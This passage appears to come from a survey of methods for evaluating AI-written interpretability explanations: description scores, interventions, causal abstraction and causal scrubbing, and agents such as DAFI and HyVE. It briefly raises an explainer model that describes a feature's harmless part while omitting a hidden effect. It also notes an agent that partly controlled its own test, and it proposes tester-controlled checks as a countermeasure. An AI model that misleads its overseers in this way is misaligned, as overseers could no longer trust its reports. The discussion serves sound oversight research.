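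Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. One removes a random half of the labels that belong to the correct description, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other adds labels that do not belong, which imitates one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests, which they regard as a minimum requirement. Only five of 18 scores met it: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation on top-and-random excerpts, which OpenAI introduced along with simulation, failed. Correlation passes on a full sample, so the failure comes from the choice of excerpts.

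AUC (the area under the ROC curve) also failed. It is the same ranking probability that serves as the surprisal and embedding scores, and researchers often report it for detection and fuzzing as well. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its description fits all of those passages plus an equal number of others. The feature is inactive on half the passages the description fits, so F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. AUC drops only to 0.9995, because those passages are a tiny share of all the non-activating ones.

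### Random networks and random directions

A description can also be correct without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap was wider in small models. As a control, they also kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the procedure can give low scores when the activations have no regular pattern.

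The features of the random networks suggest why they scored so well. One was active on "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "small". A random network still starts from the same vector whenever the same word occurs, so an autoencoder can find features for single words. These are usually easy to describe, although the explainer's description of the "small" feature was too broad and began with adjectives of size in general. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, and some of those also scored well. Heap and colleagues argue that average scores miss this difference, and they recommend a random network as a routine baseline. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

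Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one variant, every direction had to stay close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). GPT-4o mini described 200 of this variant's features, then used each description to judge which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Its judgements were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder.

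That result is weaker than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given one, so the constrained autoencoder could still learn a lot. These scores also depend only on when a feature is active, so the variant with a random, frozen encoder is more relevant. In that variant, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The score therefore falls when the activation patterns are random, but it is a poor guide to whether the directions are right. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions either. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues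 present these results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Scoring the same feature twice

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They aimed for about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

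ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

The first variance comes from lasting differences between features, and the second from changes in a single feature's score between runs. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score in every run, and a value below 0.5 is usually considered poor. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| Score | New draw of passages | New explainer | Description reworded |
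|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description should not change its score, and it barely changes simulation and detection scores. It does change fuzzing scores, which suggests that they depend partly on phrasing. Scores are least stable when new passages are drawn from the same corpus. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as they would by chance.

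Averaging several draws would make scores more reliable in some cases. If the draws are independent, the average of k of them has a reliability of k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC). For detection, reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. For simulation, the ICC is not positive, so by this formula no number of draws would be enough. The low ICCs may be partly because the sampled features do not differ much in how well they can be described, since a small variance between features also lowers the ICC.

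Averages over many features are much steadier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard description benchmark five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a gap of 0.016 between two autoencoders would be more than noise. Even so, the benchmark could not reliably separate four variants of one design. van der Ben and colleagues likewise found that which passages were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. They used only one scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact shares may not hold for other scorers or layers. They advise researchers to repeat the scoring and report how closely the runs agree before comparing autoencoders. Repetition would not expose the leaks that Chen found, because a leak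 present in every run does not make the scores vary.

For someone deciding whether to accept one particular description, a steady average is little help.

### What a low score can mean

Low scores are ambiguous too, because the problem may lie in the feature, the explainer or the metric. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for telling faulty features from faulty explanations. For each of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B, the tool shows 20 passages that activate the feature, descriptions by three explainers, and fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each description.

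Differences between the scores can help show why a description falls short. If detection is high and fuzzing is low, Kim and colleagues suspect that the explainer captured the context but missed a pattern in the tokens, such as a shared prefix. Better instructions to the explainer might fix that. If the passages have nothing visible in common and the three explainers give different descriptions, the problem is probably the feature itself, and no description will score well until someone retrains the autoencoder. But fuzzing scores change so much when a description is merely reworded that a single low score could also come from a flaw in the metric.

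Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours. They classed 45 to 51% of the features as well explained and blamed most of the failures on the features rather than the explainers. These totals are rough, because each expert labelled fewer than 170 items by hand and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. To check the labels, one of the tool's developers worked with Claude Opus 4.8 to produce reference labels for 233 features. Each expert's full set of labels had an average F1 across the five categories of 0.37 to 0.41 against this reference, and the three experts combined reached 0.62. Sorting by scores alone reached 0.36, but its mistakes were more worrying because it put 58% of the features with no coherent pattern into the well-explained group. It correctly identified only 10% of those features, compared with 67 to 87% for the experts.

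An expert found one failure that had not lowered the scores at all. A feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description matched its own feature's passages, and the expert noticed the odd gap only by reading the two descriptions side by side.

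## Scoring a description by its effect on the model's output

Suppose someone takes the neuron that is active on the colour blue and sets all its outgoing connections to zero. The neuron can no longer influence what the model writes, but it still receives the same input, so its activations do not change and the description "the colour blue" keeps the same simulation, detection and fuzzing scores. Those scores show that the network *encodes* the colour, meaning that an observer could read it off the activations, but finding out whether the network *uses* it requires changing the activation and seeing what happens to the output.

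The difference matters to anyone who acts on a description. If an engineer edits the neuron to stop the model from writing "blue", the edit will have no effect if later layers don't use the neuron's output.

### Swapping a neuron's value between two prompts

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons in the way OpenAI's descriptions suggest. In an example illustrating the method, they run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record a neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron did not carry the year to the output, even if its activations closely track years.

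The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing dates, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. Huang and colleagues first checked that GPT-2 XL could do each task, so that a failure would count against the description and not the model. They then made 256 pairs of prompts per task and counted how often the swap produced the other prompt's answer.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A single neuron may carry only a small part of a concept, so they also swapped many at once. They chose neurons in three ways: by the scores of GPT-4's descriptions, by how closely the activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, and at random. Neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones. The only exception was neurons with descriptions about numbers, and even those had far less effect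 than neurons chosen by activation.

Choosing neurons by activation shows that the method could have given a positive result. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect, so there were neurons that mattered, but the descriptions did not lead to them. The descriptions could still be true, because a neuron might serve a task that nobody tried. The groups that mattered also contained hundreds of neurons, so part of the problem may be that the method describes neurons one at a time.

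### Intervention scoring

The swap needs a task whose answer depends on the described concept, and most descriptions do not come with one. Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring to work without such a task. They amplify a feature while the subject model continues a prompt, and a scorer judges whether the description fits this text better than it fits an ordinary continuation. For a description z, the score is

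S = Eₓ [ E log p(z | i) − E log p(z | g) ]

Here x is a prompt, i is a continuation written with the feature amplified, g is an ordinary continuation, and p is the probability that the scorer assigns to the description after reading the text. If log p for "the colour blue" is −12 after g and −9 after i, the difference is 3, so the scorer assigns the description about 20 times as much probability after i as after g.

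With enough amplification, almost any feature would score well. If the model writes "blue blue blue" after every prompt, the effect is very easy to describe, but it reveals little about what the feature does at normal strength. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

σ = Eₓ [ Σₜ p(t | x) log ( p(t | x) / p′(t | x) ) ]

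The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and p and p′ are the model's probabilities without and with the intervention. If the model gives "blue" and "red" a probability of 0.5 each, and the intervention changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. If the probabilities stay the same, it is 0. Paulo and colleagues adjusted the amplification separately for each feature until the divergence was within about 10% of a target. Multiplying every feature's activation by the same number would make the comparison unfair, since the same multiple can barely affect the output for one feature and wreck it for another.

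On Gemma 2 9B, features had higher intervention scores with their own descriptions than with shuffled ones, and higher scores than the features of a random autoencoder. In layer 32, the intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores rated different descriptions of each feature. The explainer wrote the one for fuzzing from texts that activated the feature, and the other from the tokens that the intervention made more likely. The correlation therefore means that features whose triggers were harder to describe were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects.

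One such feature made the model write words related to reputation. It was active wherever a word of this kind was likely to come next, and no simple phrase covers all those contexts. Its detection score was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, the negative correlation did not hold in the early layers or in layer 41, where there was little correlation.

### Descriptions written from the output side

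Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two cheap ways to give the explainer evidence about a feature's effects. *Vocabulary projection* takes the feature's direction v and applies the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The calculation needs no text, but it leaves out the effects of later layers and works worse for features in early layers. For *token change*, the researchers instead run the network on 32 short random passages with the feature amplified and list the tokens whose scores change most.

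One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it makes the model more likely to output words about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against a feature's effects by having the subject model continue prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified. They did the same with two random features, at a fixed KL divergence. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on output tokens generally scored higher on this test than those based on activating texts. The order reversed when the test was whether sentences written to fit the description activated the feature. The gaps reached 15 to 30 percentage points.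 Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

Part of that advantage may come from length. A description passes the input test if the sentences written from it activate the feature more, on average, than neutral sentences do. If a feature is active only on business competition, the description "business competition or medieval music" should pass, because half of the sentences would activate the feature. The judge of the output texts can likewise match them to one half of a description and overlook the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions give the sentence writer more chances to include an activating token.

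Output-side evidence is clearly useful for "dead" features, which no text in the dataset activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled dead features and generated about 1,600 prompts for each, using output tokens and the descriptions based on them. At least one prompt activated the feature for 62% of those sampled from the model's main stream of activations, but for only 9% of those from its feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start marker followed by a single token, so the result supports the choice of tokens more than the wording of the descriptions.

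### Four scores for one description

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores a description in four ways, three based on activations and one on outputs. The figures below are averages for 1,000 random neurons and 1,000 random autoencoder features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, all with descriptions written from texts that activate them.

| Score | What it measures | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
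|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | whether texts written from the description activate the unit more than random texts do | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | whether natural texts that fit the description activate the unit more than those that do not | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that fit | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | whether changing the unit makes the model write about the described concept | 0.01 | 0.17 |

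Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a text that fits the description activates the unit more than a text that doesn't. Purity is the average precision over all possible activation thresholds. The scores can distinguish different faults in a description. For example, one feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts written from that description seldom activated the feature, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high.

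Faithfulness here has a narrower meaning than the match between an explanation and a network's workings. Puri and colleagues let the model continue random texts while they multiply the unit's activation by several different factors. A judge then decides which continuations contain the concept. The score is

max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations with the concept when the unit is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any factor. If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2.

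The score of 0.01 for neurons fits what Huang and colleagues found by swapping. The score is low partly because the explainer worked from activating texts, which do not show what a unit promotes. In a separate comparison on autoencoder features, descriptions based on vocabulary projection scored 0.29 for faithfulness, against 0.21 for those based on activating texts, but only 0.38 for clarity, against 0.57.

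The measure is also rough. It takes the best result over all factors and cannot fall below zero, so a unit with no effect still scores slightly above zero on average. Puri and colleagues do not check whether the altered text remains coherent. They also warn that the score works poorly for inhibitory neurons, because a concept that is already rare in the output has little room to become rarer.

### An agent that describes both ends

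*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of what triggers a feature, what effects the feature has, and how the two are connected. The agent tests each description and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

The agent tests the description of triggers on prompts that should activate the feature and on near misses that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on these two sets, so a description that is too broad loses marks even if it covers every trigger. For the effects, the agent amplifies the feature in a context where it is already active and records the change Δ in each token's score. A judge marks the tokens that fit the description, and the output score is

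(Σ Δ over promoted tokens that fit − Σ |Δ| over suppressed tokens that fit) / Σ Δ over all promoted tokens

Suppose the feature raises "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 2, and lowers "fierce" by 2. "Affectionate words" scores 5/5 = 1, and "adjectives" scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The score subtracts for lowered tokens that the description covers because an earlier version counted only promoted tokens, so broad descriptions could get full marks by covering all of them. Even with the subtraction, "adjectives" would be above the pass mark of 0.5.

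On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, against 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only triggers. Its output score was 66.7%, against 27.8% for token change. These gains came largely from revising descriptions against the scores. In a larger set of 250 features, the average output score rose from 32.5% for DAFI's first drafts to 69.5% for its final versions. Between rounds, DAFI could also replace the prompts and adjust the intervention, so it had some control over the test it had to pass. A different language model judging the same evidence agreed with 87% of the pass decisions on the output score, but this checks only the judge, not the choice of prompts.

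A separate experiment gives some evidence that the descriptions are useful outside their own test. Liu and colleagues took 500 concepts, each paired with a feature meant to steer the model towards it, and had a language model use DAFI's descriptions and scores to choose the promising pairs. Steering results were on average 23% better with selection than without it, across stricter and looser selections.

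The descriptions of both triggers and effects passed for 215 of the 250 features. The two descriptions expressed the same concept in only 29% of these cases. One such feature is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 64% the descriptions differed but had a recognisable link, as for a feature that is active on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". Liu and colleagues found no link in the remaining 7%, for example between the word "progress" and British forms such as "whilst". These shares are approximate, because two of the paper's authors independently labelled 40 features and agreed on the type of relation only 70% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used different categories on 100 features and found the two descriptions similar in 41% of cases.

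The description of the connection is the weakest of the three. The interventions can show that amplifying the "progress" feature promotes British forms, but whether the connection makes sense is a judge's opinion. The judge gives the lowest mark when the evidence doesn't support a relation in meaning between the feature's triggers and its effects. A true description would therefore fail if the triggers and effects were unrelated, and a plausible story about another feature could pass.

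### Whether the measured effect is the normal one

Amplification can put a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold a feature at a high value on every token, although it might normally be active on one token in a thousand. In steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues found that the output was mostly repeated tokens at strengths of 3 and above. A judge who looks only for the described concept could count such repetition as a success. Fixing the KL divergence limits how far the next-token probabilities move, but a small change in them can still come from a very unusual internal state. The swap by Huang and colleagues is safer in this respect because the neuron only takes values it has on real prompts.

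Gentler interventions have the opposite problem, because other features can make up for the change. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, studied features from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate a model's layers using sparse features. Altering one feature at a time often had no effect at all. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of only about 185 features had any measurable effect. To find features that work together, they compare the effect of a pair with the effects of its members:

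Syn(a, b) = M(a, b) − M(a) − M(b)

M is how much of the model's original performance the features restore. If either of two features is enough to produce the word "blue", M is 1 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair, so the synergy is −1. Removing only one of them then changes nothing. If both are needed, M is 0 for each alone and 1 for the pair, so the synergy is +1. A real pair in Llama 3.2 1B had a synergy of about +0.16. One feature was active on tokens that begin with J and apparently strengthened the other, which was active on given names.

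Golimblevskaia and colleagues found low faithfulness for every kind of description they tried on transcoder features, and they attribute this to the same redundancy. They suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits. Until someone does so, a low output score for a single feature could mean that the description is wrong, that the network does not use the feature, or that another feature has the same effect.

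The effect can also depend on the prompt. If the "war" feature makes the model write about battles after "I think", we can't tell from this that the feature normally works in sentences about business. The next token also doesn't always show the whole effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "on" and on certain verbs, and that mainly helps produce "the basis of" or "based on", which can come several words later.

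Results may not carry over to another model. Arad and colleagues improved steering on Gemma 2 9B by discarding features with low output scores, but Liu and colleagues saw no such gain on the 2B model. The experiments also used different judges, instructions and rules for setting the steering strength, so model size may not be the reason.

### When to require both descriptions

Someone who wants to monitor a model without changing it, for instance to know when it is processing medical questions, needs only a description of what triggers the feature that has passed a test on near misses. Whether later layers use the feature doesn't matter for monitoring. An engineer who wants to steer or edit the model needs a description of the feature's effects, tested at the intended strength and on prompts like those the model will receive.

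An explanation of how the network reaches an answer needs to describe both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. In a circuit, the output of one component becomes part of the input to the next, so a description that covers only one of these doesn't show how the components connect. The effect should also be measured in contexts where the feature is naturally active, since it contributes to the answer only in those contexts.

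A feature also needs descriptions of both what activates it and how it affects the output whenever the explainer might be misleading, because the explainer could describe the harmless part accurately and omit the other. Suppose a feature is active on medical questions and promotes one company's drugs. The description "medical questions" could pass every activation test without revealing the promotion. The two descriptions should be scored separately, or a false one could pass because the other is accurate. If a feature has no measurable effect alone, the description of its effects should record that, along with the strength and prompts used. Any claim about the feature's role then has to be tested on the circuit it is supposed to belong to.

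## Testing claims about circuits by intervening inside the network

An explanation of a circuit is a claim that the network runs a certain algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and its answers would be the same either way. To find out which algorithm it runs, researchers change values inside the network and check whether the output changes as the claimed algorithm implies.

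### Ablation and patching

*Ablation* replaces a component's activations with values that carry no information about the current input. Zero ablation sets them to zero, mean ablation to their average over a dataset, and resampling ablation copies them from a run on another input chosen at random. If the network then does worse at a task, the component probably contributes to that task.

The choice of replacement value can change a test's result. Suppose a component outputs roughly 5 whatever the input, and later layers have adapted to that value. Setting the output to zero could ruin the network's answers even though the component carries no information about the input. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argued for resampling, which keeps the activations in their usual range and breaks only their connection with the current input.

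A drop in performance can have other causes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the practice of removing attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in GPT-2 small. It recommends checking that the code removes exactly what the researcher intended, using a score that still has room to fall, and comparing the drop with the drop from removing similar heads, on data that wasn't used to choose the head.

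*Activation patching* compares two runs. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, so researchers can measure the behaviour by g, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They then corrupt the prompt, for example by changing the names, so that g falls. Finally, they rerun the corrupted prompt with some activations copied from the clean run. The share of the behaviour that returns is

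recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

If g is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. The result depends on both prompts, the activations copied and the measure. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components appear most important.

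A circuit is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a corrupted run. It is *minimal* if removing any one component makes it a worse match for the full network. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

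These experiments show which components matter but don't test claims about what each component computes, so a circuit can pass them even if the explainer's account of its algorithm is wrong.

### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* also copies activations from one run into another, but here the explanation has to predict the new answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds x, y and z. The claimed algorithm computes S = x + y, stores S at a certain location in the network, and then adds z. A trial has three steps:

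1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the location. According to the claim, they stand for S = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again with the recorded activations inserted. According to the claim, it should output 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network still outputs 6, the location had no effect on this answer. If it outputs 9, the location may hold only x, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

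An output of 12 only weakly supports the claim, because a network that stored y + z at this location and then added x would also output 12 (1 + 11). Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses (1, 3, 5) in place of (1, 2, 3), for which the two algorithms give 14 and 12. For random digits from 0 to 9, the two algorithms agree on about 6.7% of pairs of inputs, so a few random trials would almost certainly distinguish them.

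*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

IIA = P(network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap)

The probability is over random pairs of inputs and random choices of what to swap. In the example, a location that holds x + y scores 1, and one that holds y + z scores about 0.067. If both inputs in each pair are identical, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect IIA.

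### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory. They compare a low-level model L, which is the network, with a high-level model H, which is the claimed algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, for instance by reading the activations at the chosen location as "S = 9". A second map, ω, translates interventions, so that "insert the activations from (4, 5, 6)" becomes "set S to 9". H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

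τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the algorithm.

For interchange interventions, one can construct τ by running the network on an input, recording the activations at the location, and labeling them with the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. If two inputs produce identical activations but the variable takes different values on them, the claim fails before any intervention.

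For a very small network, a tester can check every case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built one by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The claimed algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two decisions. Each of the four places can hold any of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose one input to run and two more to supply replacements for the two intermediate decisions. Their code confirmed that the network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

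Language models have far too many inputs for that, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample. The earlier study by Geiger and colleagues did this for two networks trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The study's candidate algorithms compared matching phrases and combined the results step by step. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test questions right and partly followed this structure, while a simpler network got 46% right and showed no sign of following it.

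The tester also needs to know where the network stores each variable, which may be spread over many neurons. One way to find out is to search. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, describes a method that leaves the network unchanged and learns a small set of directions in activation space, choosing those for which swaps best reproduce the algorithm's outputs. Because the search maximises the same agreement that the test measures, the final score has to come from inputs that the search never used. Even then, a sufficiently flexible search can make a false mechanism pass the test.

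*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA forces researchers to propose an algorithm before they have studied the network, and restricts them to tasks for which they can specify a complete one. An AI explainer makes the first problem less serious, since it can study the network and propose many algorithms with little effort. The second problem remains, because nobody can specify a complete algorithm for a task like writing a sympathetic letter.

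### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention should change the network's answer in a predicted way. *Causal scrubbing* instead makes as many changes as possible that should leave the answer unchanged, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

A hypothesis here consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the claimed algorithm, and a correspondence that assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. By implication, any part of the network without a counterpart in the algorithm is irrelevant. For the network that adds three numbers, the procedure runs as follows:

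1. Draw a reference input at random, say (1, 2, 3), and work backwards from the output.
2. According to the hypothesis, the output depends only on S and z. For S, draw any input with x + y = 3, such as (0, 3, 8). For z, draw any input with z = 3, such as (7, 2, 3).
3. Continue upstream. The activations for S should depend on x = 0 and y = 3 but not on z, so compute them with z taken from yet another input. Treat the activations for z in the same way, with x and y taken from another input.
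4. Give every part of the network that has no counterpart in the algorithm its activations from a random input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture and compare it with the right answer for the reference input, which is 6. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.

If the hypothesis is correct, the network still outputs 6, although hardly any of its activations came from a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location for S really held y + z, step 3 would have changed its value and the output would usually be wrong.

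Redwood Research reported the result as the share of performance recovered:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after all the replacements, and L_random is its loss when the labels are shuffled. If a hypothesis treats every activation as important, no replacements are allowed and the percentage of loss recovered is 100%, so interpreting the percentage also requires considering how much the hypothesis rules out.

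Redwood's first test case was a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding details about how the first two heads get their information gave a recovery of 88%. Adding details about the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. Testing the most detailed hypothesis involved mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but wrong or incomplete in some details.

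The second case was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" occurs earlier in a text, the model predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". Researchers had a simple account of how a two-layer model does this, in which one head records which token came before each position and a second head uses this to find what followed "Harry" last time. This account recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood then revised it so that the second head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could flow along several more paths, which raised the recovery to 86%. The low score was useful because it showed that a widely accepted explanation was missing a lot.

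Deciding what counts as a good score is harder. A few months after publication, one of Redwood's researchers said they did not really know what such percentages meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs on which the network fails. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of any non-toy network, and that these results had led the team to give up interpretability work. Another researcher found that an existing explanation of a toy network for modular arithmetic held up well under scrubbing.

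A true explanation can also be hard to test for practical reasons. Scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs on which a variable has exactly the same value, so if a component tracks a continuous quantity such as the proportion of open brackets, there may be few inputs to swap with. If a hypothesis concerns particular names at five positions in a text, the dataset may contain only one such text. The amount of computation can also grow exponentially, because the procedure recomputes a component once for every path from it to the output. A graph with 20 layers of two fully connected components each has about a million paths.

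### Submitting an AI-written mechanism

Several AI agents already run interventions to check their own explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that proposes three to five hypotheses about a component in each round, chooses the next experiments, and decides when to give a final answer. *Mechanist* (2026) uses separate agents for hypotheses, experiments and verification, and adds a review by another model. In both systems, the quality of the test depends on the skill of the models that run it.

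*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such tests are. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, writes a plan for an intervention and runs the code. Human judges rated a sample of the plans from 0 (tests none of the hypothesis's claims) to 2 (tests all of them).

| Model running HyVE | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Share of code runs without errors |
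|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.71 | 62% |

In a network that detected spam keywords, the agent hypothesised that a component recognised spam patterns by combining information from earlier words. The component actually checked each word separately. The agent planned to alter the component and see whether performance dropped, but performance would drop whether or not the component combined earlier words, so the test could not have exposed the false part of the hypothesis. If no hypothesis is supported after three rounds, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation, which a reader could easily mistake for a tested one.

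An agent that isn't given a procedure may skip intervention. Khan and colleagues gave the same kind of task to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and it intervened in only 15 of 31 cases. It relied on observation in 12 cases, and in the other four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network.

HyVE was also tested on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. The circuit had ten components, some of them redundant. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE described eight correctly and two partly correctly. With GPT-5.4, it got six right, three partly right and one wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got one right and seven wrong, mainly because it treated activations that correlated with the answer as causes of it. Ablating those components properly would have shown that they had little effect on the answer.

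It is safer to let the explainer propose the mechanism and have someone else control the test. The methods above suggest a protocol:

1. Before the explainer submits anything, the tester fixes the input distribution, the rule for choosing interventions, the score, the pass mark and the number of trials. The rule must work for any algorithm, for example "replace each variable with probability one half, using a random second input". The explainer may know the rule but not the inputs drawn.
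2. The explainer submits the algorithm as a graph whose steps are runnable code, along with a correspondence that specifies which activations hold each variable.
3. A fixed program, the same for every explainer, works out the interventions from the graph. It performs them on both the network and the algorithm, compares the outputs, and scrubs everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant or interchangeable.
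4. The tester runs the same trials on control circuits, such as randomly chosen components of the same number and type. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites studies in which researchers removed many heads and layers with little loss, so a circuit can look good only because the task is easy to preserve.
5. The tester publishes every submission, including those that failed or crashed, and draws new inputs whenever the explainer revises its hypothesis.

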